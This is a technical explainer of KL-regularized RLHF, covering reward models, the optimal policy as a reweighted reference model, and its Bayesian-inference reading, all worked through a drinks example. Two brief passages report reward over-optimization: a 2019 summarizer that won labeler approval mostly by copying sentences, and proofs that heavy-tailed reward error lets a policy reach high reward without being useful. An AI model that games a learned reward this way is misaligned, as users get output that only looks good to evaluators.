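# KL-regularized RLHF: reward maximization, or fitting a target distribution?

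## How RLHF trains a model, and three answers to what it optimizes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its responses. Developers show people several responses to the same prompt and ask which is best. They fit a second model to these judgements so that it can give responses a numerical score, then train the language model to produce responses that score well, with a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. OpenAI used RLHF for InstructGPT in 2022 and, with slightly different data collection, for ChatGPT. Developers now combine it with other training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes supervised training on example conversations, preference training (where RLHF dominates) and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the score with a check,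 such as whether the answer to a sum is right.

Researchers agree on the math of RLHF but disagree about how to describe its aim. Some say it maximizes reward subject to a KL penalty. Others say it fits the model to a probability distribution, and that talking about reward obscures this. A third group judges the result against the preferences of the people who compared the responses.

### A language model as a distribution over responses

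A language model takes a text as input and gives a probability to every token that might come next, a token being a word or a piece of one. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of a whole response y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

For any prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible responses, and generating text means drawing one sample from it. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution is called a policy because it sets the probability of each action. In RLHF, the action is normally the whole response, and the episode ends once that response is scored.

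These distributions are too large to write out. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token responses. A toy case is easier to follow. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as the possible answers. We add water as a third answer and suppose that before RLHF the model suggests coffee with probability 0.6, tea with probability 0.3 and water with probability 0.1.

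These starting probabilities come from the reference model, π_ref, which developers choose and whose weights stay fixed while training changes a copy of it, the policy. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), one of the earliest applications of RLHF to language models, started from a version of GPT-2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, first trained GPT-3 to imitate answers that hired labelers had written to about 13,000 prompts, and used the result as the reference. This extra step matters because a model trained only on web text just continues whatever text it receives. In Lambert's example, Llama 3.1 405B Base completed "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with the right name and then ran on into scraps of unrelated web pages.

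### Human comparisons and the learned reward

People find it hard to score responses consistently out of ten. Ziegler and colleagues noticed this in early trials, so they asked labelers to pick the best of four responses instead. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to rank four to nine responses, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

To turn pairs into scores, developers assume a model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Each response has a score r, and the probability that a person prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends on the two scores:

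P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(r(x, y₁)) leaves an expression that depends only on the gap between the scores. With a gap of zero, people are equally likely to choose either response. With a gap of ln 2, about 0.69, they choose the higher-scoring response two times in three. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) fitted rewards this way to people's judgements of short video clips. It compares the gap to the difference in Elo points between two chess players, which also predicts how often one beats the other.

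The reward model is usually a language model with one extra output, a single number that scores a response. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the loss is −ln P(the chosen response is preferred to the rejected one). This loss is 0.69 when the two scores are equal, 0.22 when the chosen response leads by ln 4, and 1.61 when it trails by ln 4. Training therefore widens the gaps that agree with the labelers and narrows or reverses the others. The resulting learned reward approximates the score that an accurate model of the human judgements would give, which might be called the true reward.

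In the drinks example, suppose the learned rewards are 0 for coffee, ln 2 for tea and ln 4 for water. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, labelers choose tea over coffee two times in three, water over tea two times in three, and water over coffee four times in five.

Only the gaps between scores matter, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the labelers' own written answers averaged zero, which doesn't change any prediction. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled theirs to a variance of 1. This keeps the responses in the same order, but a gap of ln 2 no longer means odds of two to one.

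The labelers behind the scores often disagree. In the InstructGPT project, two training labelers agreed on which of two responses was better 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on another group. The models correctly predicted 69.6% of the new group's choices, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. The scores therefore carry over fairly well to other labelers from the same pool, but they still mispredict a large share of individual choices.

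### The final stage: reward minus a penalty

In the last stage the policy generates responses to a stock of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to raise the probability of responses that did well. What counts as doing well is the score minus a correction:

r(x, y) − β · ln [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The correction is positive when the policy now produces the response more readily than the reference model would, and negative when it does so less readily. Averaging over the policy's own responses gives the KL-regularized objective:

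J(π) = (expected reward under π) − β · KL(π, π_ref)

Developers added the second term mainly to keep the policy near text on which the learned reward is reliable. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

KL(P, Q) = the sum over all outcomes y of P(y) · ln [P(y) / Q(y)]

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Each nat of divergence lowers the objective by β units of reward, so the coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty.

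Suppose the reference model Q chooses coffee half the time and tea half the time, while the trained policy P chooses coffee nine times in ten. Then KL(P, Q) = 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats. With β = 1, the shift towards coffee improves the KL-regularized objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.37.

Swapping the two arguments gives a different number. KL(Q, P) is 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. The average is weighted by the first distribution, so outcomes that it never produces contribute nothing. If the policy stopped producing tea, KL(P, Q) would rise only to ln 2, about 0.69, but KL(Q, P) would become infinite, because Q would still produce tea half the time and P would assign it zero probability.

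KL divergence is asymmetric, so its direction matters when training a policy to approach a target distribution. Reverse KL is KL(policy, target). It is large when the policy puts probability on responses that are very unlikely under the target, but it can be small even when the policy covers only part of the target. Forward KL is KL(target, policy), which is large when the policy misses something that the target covers. Ordinary supervised training on example texts minimizes a forward KL, with the examples as the target. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that RLHF minimizes a reverse KL, and contrasts it with generative distributional control, a fine-tuning method that minimizes the forward KL to a chosen target.

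The penalty in J also takes the policy as its first argument, but it measures the distance to the reference model, not to a target. With this order, the penalty stays finite when the policy drops responses. In the drinks example, a policy that suggests water every time is ln(1/0.1), or 2.3 nats, from the reference model. The penalty would be infinite if the policy produced a response to which the reference model gives zero probability.

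In practice β is often small. Ziegler and colleagues set it to 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1. For continuing a story in a cheerful style, they adjusted β during training until the divergence settled at 10 nats. At that divergence, the policy's responses are about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, taking the geometric average.

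### Three senses of "objective"

People who disagree about the objective of RLHF are sometimes using the word for different things.

A training program's objective is the number that each update is meant to raise. For RLHF this is J, estimated from samples, though real programs depart from the formula. Ouyang and colleagues added a third term to the objective for their InstructGPT models, a reward for continuing to predict ordinary web text well, because plain RLHF had made the models worse at some standard language tasks. If a program adjusts β during training, its objective changes too.

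The word can also mean the solution, the distribution that maximizes J. The distinction between J and this distribution matters in practice because a program can raise J for a long time without coming near its maximum.

What the designers want can also differ from the objective they specify. Korbak's doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), defines alignment as the problem of specifying an objective that represents the designers' intended goal. The two differed in the summarization experiments of 2019. Labelers preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones in 96% of cases, so by that measure training had succeeded. But the model was mostly copying, and 71% of the sentences in its summaries came whole from the post. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that labelers had checked for accuracy by looking for copied sentences, and concluded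 that the labelers had not judged the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly about 40 contractors and the researchers who instructed them, and not to human values in any broader sense.

### Three candidates, and a prompt on which they differ

The simplest answer is that RLHF maximizes reward. Ouyang and colleagues describe the last stage as fine-tuning the model to maximize the reward model's output, with a KL penalty to prevent over-optimization. On this view, the penalty is needed only because the reward model is flawed.

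A rival candidate is the distribution at which J is highest, usually written π*:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used the formula to calculate how much reward a perfect optimizer could reach at a given divergence, and compared their trained models with that maximum. Korbak and colleagues argue that RLHF succeeds because it fits the model to π*, and that reward maximization is another description of the procedure that happens to be correct for one particular choice of reward.

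The remaining candidate is the distribution of human preferences. Xiao and colleagues want the policy to give each response the probability exp(r) divided by the sum of exp(r) over all responses. Under the extension of the Bradley-Terry model to many options, this is the choice distribution, meaning how often people would pick each response if offered all of them at once. Xiao and colleagues prove that standard RLHF does not in general produce this distribution, even when the learned reward captures human preferences perfectly.

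On "Please suggest a drink" the candidates give three different models. The table sets them beside the reference model, with β = 1.

| Distribution | Coffee | Tea | Water | Expected reward | KL from reference model (nats) | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Pure reward maximization | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.39 | 2.30 | −0.92 |
| Target distribution | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
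| Choice distribution | 1/7 | 2/7 | 4/7 | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.21 |

Pure reward maximization gives water every time, however small its lead. Xiao and colleagues note that a 51 to 49 split among labelers would be enough. Measured by J, this policy is worse than no training. The target distribution gives coffee and tea equal probability, because labelers choose tea twice as often as coffee but the reference model started with the opposite ratio, and the two cancel. The choice distribution doesn't depend on the reference model, and it gives water the highest probability, 4/7. It would match the target distribution if the reference model had suggested all three drinks equally often and β stayed at 1.

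The candidates differ this much because the prompt has no right answer. If the prompt were an arithmetic problem, the reference model might give the right answer and a wrong one equally often, while 99 of 100 labelers chose the right one. Pure reward maximization would then always give the right answer, and with β = 1 the target distribution and the choice distribution would both give it 99% of the time. Accordingly, Xiao and colleagues ask for a match with human preferences only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge a case for caring only about the single best output in translation or summarization.

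## The exact result: the optimum is a reweighted reference model

The target distribution π* is an exact solution, and proving that it maximizes the KL-regularized objective takes little more than the definition of KL divergence. The same proof gives the score of every other policy. For any policy π,

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π, π*)

The right side combines the reward and the penalty in J into a single distance from π*, and the remaining term, β ln Z, doesn't depend on the policy.

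The result is much older than RLHF. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) traces the formula for π* to work in information theory by Kullback and Khairat (1966) and Csiszár (1975) on projecting one distribution onto a set of others. Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007) developed the objective in control theory, where it is called KL-control, and Korbak and colleagues (2022) stated the result for RLHF.

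### The proof, line by line

Fix one prompt, so that x can drop out of the notation. The target distribution is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the sum over all responses of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). In other words, Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's own responses. Taking the logarithm turns the products into sums:

ln π*(y) = ln π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − ln Z

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, starts the proof from the definition of the divergence between a policy and the target:

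KL(π, π*) = Σ π(y) · [ln π(y) − ln π*(y)]

Substituting the expression for ln π*(y) gives

KL(π, π*) = Σ π(y) · [ln π(y) − ln π_ref(y) − r(y)/β + ln Z]

The first two terms in the bracket average to KL(π, π_ref). The reward term averages to the expected reward divided by β. The last term is the same for every response, so it comes out of the sum unchanged:

KL(π, π*) = KL(π, π_ref) − (expected reward under π)/β + ln Z

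Multiplying by β makes J appear on the right, because J is the expected reward minus β · KL(π, π_ref):

β KL(π, π*) = β ln Z − J(π)

Rearranging gives the identity. Korbak and colleagues write it with a proportionality sign, omitting β ln Z. This doesn't affect their argument because the term is the same for every policy.

The drinks example makes a convenient check. Its rewards of 0, ln 2 and ln 4 give factors exp(r/β) of 1, 2 and 4 at β = 1, so

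Z = 0.6 · 1 + 0.3 · 2 + 0.1 · 4 = 1.6

and ln Z = 0.470. Dividing each product by 1.6 gives the target probabilities, 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25. The target's J is 0.607 − 0.137 = 0.470, as the identity requires. The policy that always suggests water scores −0.916, which is 1.386 below the maximum. Its KL divergence from π* is ln(1/0.25), which is also 1.386. (Water's reward happens to be the same number, but that is a coincidence.)

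The proof above starts from the formula for π*. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the formula with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard method for maximizing a function under a constraint, here that the probabilities add up to 1. At the optimum, the corrected score r(y) − β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)], which RLHF tries to raise, must be the same for every response. Otherwise, moving a little probability from a response with a low corrected score to one with a high corrected score would raise J. Solving for π gives π*, and the common value is β ln Z. In the drinks example, the corrected scores are 0 − ln(0.375/0.6) for coffee, ln 2 − ln(0.375/0.3) for tea and ln 4 − ln(0.25/0.1) for water, which all equal 0.470.

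This condition can be used to train a model. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, trains the policy to minimize the variance of the corrected score, using the version of the policy that generated the data as the reference model. If the network can represent the target, the variance is zero if and only if the policy equals the target.

### What the identity implies for every policy

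Since KL divergence is zero between identical distributions and positive otherwise, the maximum of J is β ln Z, and only π* reaches it. Fan instead derives uniqueness from the strict concavity of J, which means that a mixture of two different policies always scores higher than the average of their scores. If two different policies were both optimal, their mixture would therefore score higher than either.

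The identity also implies that a policy falls short of the best possible J by exactly β times its KL divergence from π*. In the drinks example, the untrained reference model scores 0.347, which is 0.123 short, and its divergence from π* is 0.123 nats. When β is small, a training run could come close to the best possible J while its policy is still far from π*. At the β of 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used for Reddit summaries, a policy 10 nats from π* would lose only 0.3 in J.

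Real training can't search all possible distributions. It can reach only those that a given network expresses under some setting of its weights, and π* may not be among them. The identity still holds for each policy that is within reach, so the policy with the highest J is the one with the smallest reverse KL to π*, the runner-up on one measure is the runner-up on the other, and so on down the list. For two policies π and π′,

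J(π′) − J(π) = β · [KL(π, π*) − KL(π′, π*)]

With β = 0.1, a policy whose J is 0.2 higher than another's is 2 nats closer to the target in KL divergence. In this sense, maximizing a penalized reward and fitting a distribution are the same optimization problem, even when the optimum cannot be reached.

The equivalence holds only for reverse KL. Suppose one policy suggests coffee and tea equally often and never suggests water, while a second suggests water 80% of the time and coffee and tea 10% each. The first has the higher J (0.182 against −0.196) and the smaller reverse KL (0.288 against 0.666). Its forward KL, however, is infinite, because the target suggests water a quarter of the time, while the second policy's is about 0.70. Zhang points out a similar difference for the training method based on corrected scores, which measures distance by the average squared log-ratio between policy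 and target. That method and maximizing J have the same optimum if the network can represent π*, but otherwise they may lead to different policies.

RLHF trains one network on many prompts, and each prompt has its own Z and target. Averaging the identity over prompts shows that J equals the average maximum minus β times the average divergence from the target. Since J weights each prompt by how often it appears in training, a network with limited capacity may get closer to the targets for common prompts by moving further from those for rare ones.

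### When the identity holds

The algebra is valid only if β is positive, Z is finite, and the policy never produces responses that have zero probability under the reference model.

At β = 0, the formula for π* divides by zero and J reduces to expected reward. There may then be many optimal policies or none. If two responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal. If rewards approach an upper limit that no response reaches, no policy is optimal.

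A policy that breaks the last condition has an infinite penalty, so it can't be optimal. Standard language models meet the condition because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. Sampling rules that cut off unlikely tokens can break it.

Dymetman and Fan both assume that the reward has an upper bound, which guarantees that Z is finite. If no reward exceeds M, then Z can't exceed exp(M/β). Without a bound, Z may be finite for some values of β and infinite for others. Suppose that the reference model gives responses 1, 2, 3 and so on the probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and that response n has reward n. The policy that always gives response n has a KL penalty of β · n · ln 2, so it scores about n · (1 − 0.69β). If β is 2, this score falls as n rises. If β is 1, it grows without limit, so J has no maximum and Z is infinite. In this example, Z is finite only when β is greater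 than 1/ln 2, about 1.44.

In that example, a strong enough penalty restores the optimum. No penalty is strong enough when the reward has a heavy tail under the reference model, meaning that the probability of extreme scores falls more slowly than any exponential, because Z is then infinite at every β. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error in a learned reward is heavy-tailed, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward despite the KL penalty but are no more useful than the reference model. The paper also measures the tails of reward models and finds them consistent with light-tailed error.

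Deployed language models have a finite vocabulary and a limit on response length, as Zhang assumes, so there are finitely many possible responses and Z is finite. Even so, a few responses with extreme scores can supply most of the sum and therefore receive most of the probability in π*.

### Shifting and scaling the reward

Adding a constant c to every reward multiplies both exp(r/β) and Z by exp(c/β). These factors cancel, so π* does not change, and J rises by c for every policy. π* is also unchanged if the constant differs from prompt to prompt. The arbitrary zero point of the learned reward therefore has no effect on the target.

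Scaling the rewards does change the target, but only as changing β would. The formula for π* contains the reward and the penalty strength only as the ratio r/β, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled their rewards to a variance of 1. If the raw scores had a standard deviation of s, a penalty strength of β on the rescaled scores corresponds to sβ on the raw ones. Values of β from different projects are comparable only if the projects also report the scale of their rewards.

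Other transformations of the reward move the target, even when they keep the responses in the same order. In *Relative Trajectory Balance is equivalent to Trust-PCL*, Deleu, Nouri and colleagues (2025) traced a reported failure of KL-regularized reinforcement learning to such a mistake. Venkatraman and colleagues had wanted to reweight the clusters in a model that generated points in a plane from 25 equally likely clusters, but reinforcement learning with a KL penalty missed some of them. Deleu and colleagues found that the experiment had used the exponential of the intended score as the reward, so the optimum contained an exponential inside an exponential. After correcting the reward and adopting the rival method's sampling scheme, they recovered the intended distribution as accurately as the rival method had. In the drinks example, the same mistake would move the target from 0.375, 0.375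 and 0.25 to 0.175, 0.238 and 0.587.

### From a strong penalty to none

Z cancels when we divide the target probabilities of two responses, so the target's odds between y₁ and y₂ equal the reference model's odds times exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β). This factor approaches 1 for every pair as β grows, so π* approaches the reference model. When β is small, even a small gap in reward produces a large factor. Water's reward is ln 2 higher than tea's, so the factor is 2 at β = 1, 4 at β = 0.5 and 1,024 at β = 0.1.

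| β | Coffee | Tea | Water | Expected reward | KL from reference model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (limit) | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.347 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.490 | 0.347 | 0.163 | 0.467 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 0.607 | 0.137 |
| 0.5 | 0.176 | 0.353 | 0.471 | 0.897 | 0.570 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.997 | 1.384 | 2.279 |
| Zero (limit) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.386 | 2.303 |

Dymetman proves that, for bounded rewards, the expected reward under π* always rises as β falls, and that its slope with respect to 1/β is the variance of the reward under π*. In the drinks example, that variance is 0.293 at β = 1, so raising 1/β from 1 to 1.1 should add about 0.029 to the expected reward, and it does. Once nearly all the probability is on responses with the same reward, the variance is close to zero and lowering β further barely raises the expected reward.

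As β decreases, a response's probability rises while its reward is above the current average, and falls if the average later exceeds it. Tea's probability rises at first as coffee's falls, peaks at 38% when β is about 0.77, and then falls as water's rises.

If one response has the highest reward, the limit at β = 0 puts all the probability on it. If several tie for the highest reward, Dymetman shows that the limit is the reference model restricted to those responses, which keep their relative probabilities. For example, if labelers liked tea as much as water, so that both had reward ln 4, the limit would be tea 75% of the time and water 25%, because the reference model suggests tea three times as often as water. When the reward is a yes-or-no check, this limit is the filtered model.

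The divergence from the reference model is also at most minus the logarithm of the probability that the reference model gives to the top-scoring responses. For water this bound is ln 10, or 2.303 nats. If the reference model gave the best response a probability of one in a million, the bound would be 13.8 nats.

Between the two limits, the targets give the best available trade-off between reward and divergence, as Wang and colleagues note. If some other policy had the same divergence from the reference model as π* but a higher expected reward, it would have a higher J, which is impossible by the identity. Ziegler and colleagues relied on this when they compared their trained models with a perfect optimizer. Along the trade-off curve, a small increase in expected reward adds divergence at a rate of 1/β nats per unit of reward, which is 1 nat at β = 1 and 10 nats at β = 0.1.

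### The same result token by token

A language model generates one token at a time, so the target over whole responses has to correspond to some set of next-token probabilities. Zhang gives them explicitly. Let s be the text so far (the prompt plus any tokens already generated) and define its soft value as

F(s) = β ln [average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations of s]

For a finished response, F is just the reward. For the bare prompt, F is β ln Z, the ceiling on J. The target's probability for the next token a is

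π*(a | s) = π_ref(a | s) · exp([F(sa) − F(s)]/β)

where sa is the text with a added. The next-token distribution has the same form as the whole-response one, with the soft value of the extended text in place of the reward.

Deleu and colleagues prove that the product of these next-token probabilities is π*. In the log of the product, each intermediate soft value is added at the token that completes its piece of text and subtracted at the next token, so these values cancel. Of the value terms, only the reward at the end and β ln Z at the start remain.

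The drinks example needs a second token to show this. Let the possible responses be "hot coffee", "hot tea" and "cold water", with the same rewards and overall probabilities as before. The reference model starts with "hot" 90% of the time and then chooses coffee over tea two times in three. At β = 1, the average of exp(r) is 2/3 · 1 + 1/3 · 2 = 4/3 after "hot" and 4 after "cold". The target therefore starts with "hot" with probability 0.9 · (4/3)/1.6 = 0.75 and with "cold" with probability 0.1 · 4/1.6 = 0.25. After "hot", coffee and tea are equally likely. The full responses therefore have probabilities 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, as before.

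Computing F for every text by averaging over full continuations would repeat many calculations. *PITA* (2025), a paper on steering a language model during generation, instead works backwards from the last token to the first. It uses the fact that F(s) equals β times the logarithm of the average of exp(F(sa)/β) over next tokens a, so each step needs only the values already computed for texts one token longer.

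The soft value can differ greatly from the average reward of the continuations. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to start with token A or token B. After B, the reward is always 1. After A, the reward is 10 with probability 0.01 and 0 otherwise, so the average is 0.1. At β = 1, the soft value of B is 1, but the soft value of A is ln(0.01 · exp(10) + 0.99), or about 5.4. The target distribution therefore gives A a probability of about 99%. Reweighting the opening tokens by exp(average reward) would give it 29%.

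The target can favor A because it also changes the probabilities of the tokens that follow. After A, it produces the response with reward 10 more than 99% of the time. The average reward assumes that the reference model writes the rest of the response, whereas the soft value accounts for better continuations and the KL penalty for steering towards them. Zhang shows that updates which reweight each token by its average future reward generally aim at a different distribution from π*.

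Soft values are hard to estimate by sampling when they depend on rare high rewards. Ten sampled continuations of A would miss the good response 90% of the time and give an estimate of 0. Zhang proves that the natural estimate, the logarithm of a sample average, is too low on average, and notes that this dependence gets worse as β shrinks.

RLHF programs usually don't compute soft values this way. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes how they add the reward model's score at the end of the response and subtract a penalty at each token, equal to β times the difference between the policy's log-probability for the token and the reference model's. These differences add up to the log-ratio for the whole response, so the total is still the corrected score used to compute J.

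Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a policy's shortfall in J is β times the sum of its next-step divergences from the optimal policy, averaged over the sequences the policy generates. In the hot-and-cold version of the drinks example, the reference model's shortfall is 0.123, of which 0.072 comes from the opening token and 0.051 from the choice between coffee and tea. Steps the policy rarely reaches contribute little, even if it would behave badly there.

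The token-level form assumes that the text so far and the next token completely determine the new text. This holds in plain text generation, but an agent that calls a search engine or runs a program may get a random result. Suppose the reward of 10 after A depends on a tool that succeeds one time in a hundred, whatever the policy writes. The policy can't improve those odds, so the value of A is now the plain average, 0.1, and the optimal policy chooses A 29% of the time.

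Reweighting whole transcripts by exp(r/β) would still give A 99% of the probability, but it would also make the tool succeed almost every time, which no policy can do. Liu calls this reweighting risk-seeking and distinguishes it from the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, which keeps the environment's true probabilities. For such agents, the optimal policy still reweights the reference model at each step, using ordinary averages over the tool's results and soft values over the policy's own choices. Any other policy still scores lower on the objective by β times its divergence from the optimal policy.

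## Reading the optimum as Bayesian conditioning

The formula for π* multiplies the probability of each response under the reference model by a weight, then divides by a constant. Bayes' rule has the same form. It multiplies the prior, which is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence arrives, by the likelihood, which is the probability of the evidence if that hypothesis were true. It then divides by the overall probability of the evidence to get the posterior. Korbak and colleagues propose taking this resemblance literally and treating KL-regularized RLHF as an approximate way to update the reference model on evidence supplied by the reward.

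The mathematics of this proposal is correct for plain text generation. Its implications for training depend on what we treat as the hypotheses and the evidence.

### The optimality event

In this reading, the possible responses are the hypotheses, the reference model is the prior over them, and the evidence is an invented yes-or-no event O, called optimality. The idea comes from control as inference, a framework that Levine (2018) explains in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* for agents that act over many steps. Levine gives each step a variable that equals 1 if the step is optimal, and sets the probability that it equals 1 to the exponential of the step's reward. He grants that this may look "peculiar and arbitrary" at first, and defends it by the posterior it produces.

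Korbak and colleagues use a single optimality variable for the whole response:

P(O = 1 | y) = exp(r(y))

Bayes' rule then gives

P(y | O = 1) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)) / P(O = 1)

This is the target distribution at β = 1, with P(O = 1) in place of Z. For any other penalty strength, r/β replaces r. In Korbak and colleagues' example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. O = 1 is then the event that the text is inoffensive, P(O = 1) is the probability that a random sample from the reference model is inoffensive, and the posterior is the reference model's distribution over texts, conditional on the text being inoffensive.

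A probability can't exceed 1, so the construction needs rewards that are never positive. The appendix to the paper states this as a technical assumption. The drinks example breaks it, because water has a reward of ln 4 and exp(ln 4) is 4. Levine gives the remedy, which is to subtract the highest reward from every reward. Subtracting a constant leaves π* unchanged, so nothing is lost as long as the reward has an upper limit. The rewards for coffee, tea and water become −ln 4, −ln 2 and 0, and the probabilities of optimality become 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The overall probability of the evidence is

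P(O = 1) = 0.6 · 1/4 + 0.3 · 1/2 + 0.1 · 1 = 0.4

and the posterior is 0.15/0.4, 0.15/0.4 and 0.1/0.4, or 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, as before.

### The training objective as a bound on the evidence

Computing P(O = 1) requires a sum over every possible response, which no computer can carry out. Variational inference is a standard method for handling such sums. Statisticians choose a manageable family of distributions and look for the member closest to the posterior in reverse KL by maximizing a lower bound on the log probability of the evidence.

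The bound takes three steps. Start with the sum, now for any β:

ln P(O = 1) = ln Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

Multiply and divide each term by the probability that some policy π gives the response:

ln P(O = 1) = ln Σ π(y) · [π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / π(y)]

The right side is now the logarithm of an average over the policy's responses. By Jensen's inequality, the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, so

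ln P(O = 1) ≥ (expected reward under π)/β − KL(π, π_ref) = J(π)/β

Statisticians call the right side the evidence lower bound, and RLHF maximizes β times this quantity. The two sides differ by KL(π, π*). This restates the identity for J. In the drinks example with the shifted rewards and β = 1, the log-probability of the evidence is ln 0.4, or −0.916. The bound is −1.040 for the reference model and −2.303 for the policy that always suggests water. For the target distribution, the bound equals the log-probability of the evidence.

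In this derivation, the KL penalty follows from having a prior, so it would be needed even if the reward were perfect. Developers originally added it to guard against unreliable rewards. Levine assumes a uniform prior over actions, which turns the penalty into a bonus for randomness. A uniform prior would be useless for a language model because nearly all strings of tokens are gibberish, and it makes each one as likely as a good sentence. The reference model, used as the prior, supplies the policy's information about language.

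### Choosing a target and reaching it

On this basis, Korbak and colleagues divide the work into two problems, modelling and inference. Modelling means writing down the distribution that the developers want, and inference means producing samples from it or from something close to it.

Exponentiating a reward is the usual way to write down a target, but there are others. Suppose a dialogue system must never swear and should otherwise behave as before. The target is then

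π*(y) = π_ref(y) · b(y) / Z

where b(y) is 1 if the response contains no curse word and 0 if it contains one. (The paper prints the definition of b the wrong way round, although its next sentence makes the intention clear.) Responses with curse words get probability zero, and all the others keep their relative probabilities.

Reweighting and filtering define different target distributions, and a better training algorithm cannot make up for choosing the wrong one. In the drinks example, a filter that accepts only tea and water suggests tea 75% of the time, water 25% of the time and coffee never. It has an expected reward of 0.87 and a KL divergence of 0.92 nats from the reference model. Exponential reweighting at β = 0.5 still suggests coffee 18% of the time, but it has a slightly higher expected reward, 0.90, and a lower divergence, 0.57 nats. Which target is better depends on whether coffee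 is unacceptable or merely less popular.

RLHF does inference variationally, by training a model to approximate the target distribution. The simplest sampling method is filtering, in which the reference model generates responses until a program accepts one. Other methods adjust the reference model's next-token probabilities as it writes. Korbak and colleagues argue that separating the choice of target from inference also separates two kinds of failure. A trained system may swear because the target is wrong, for example if the developers left words off their list, or because training stopped far from the target. More training helps only in the second case.

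*Agentic Monte Carlo* (Hwang, Suri and colleagues, 2026) uses this separation to avoid training the policy. Many of the strongest language models are available only through a paid interface, so outsiders can't change their weights. The method treats such a model as the prior and samples from the posterior over whole task attempts. It runs several attempts in parallel, uses a small trained model to predict how much reward each will earn, and periodically drops weak attempts and duplicates strong ones. If the predictions were exact, the distribution of surviving attempts would approach π* as the number of attempts grew. The method beat prompting alone on simulated web shopping, science experiments and a crafting game. With enough parallel attempts, it also beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that needs full access to a model's weights.

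Those results are better evidence that the Bayesian reading is useful in practice than that the samples follow π*. Hwang and colleagues train their predictor on plain future reward, not on the soft value that the exact method requires. They also say that users may want only the best attempt, as in their experiments, and keeping only that one pushes the results further towards high reward than sampling from π* would.

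### A literal conditional

Filtering extends from yes-or-no tests to any reward with a known upper limit r_max. Draw a response from the reference model and accept it with probability

exp([r(y) − r_max]/β)

Suppose we draw a response y from π_ref, accept it with probability exp([r(y) − r_max]/β), and draw again if it is rejected. The accepted responses follow π* exactly. Each draw produces and accepts y with probability π_ref(y) · exp([r(y) − r_max]/β). Summing this over all responses gives the overall acceptance rate, Z · exp(−r_max/β). Dividing the first probability by this rate gives π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z, which is π*(y).

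In the drinks example with β = 1, the acceptance rates are 1/4 for coffee, 1/2 for tea and 1 for water. Of 1,000 samples from the reference model, about 600 are coffee, 300 are tea and 100 are water. The procedure keeps about 150, 150 and 100 of these, or 37.5%, 37.5% and 25% of the 400 kept. So π* is an ordinary conditional distribution, that of the reference model's responses given that a randomized judge with these acceptance rates has approved them.

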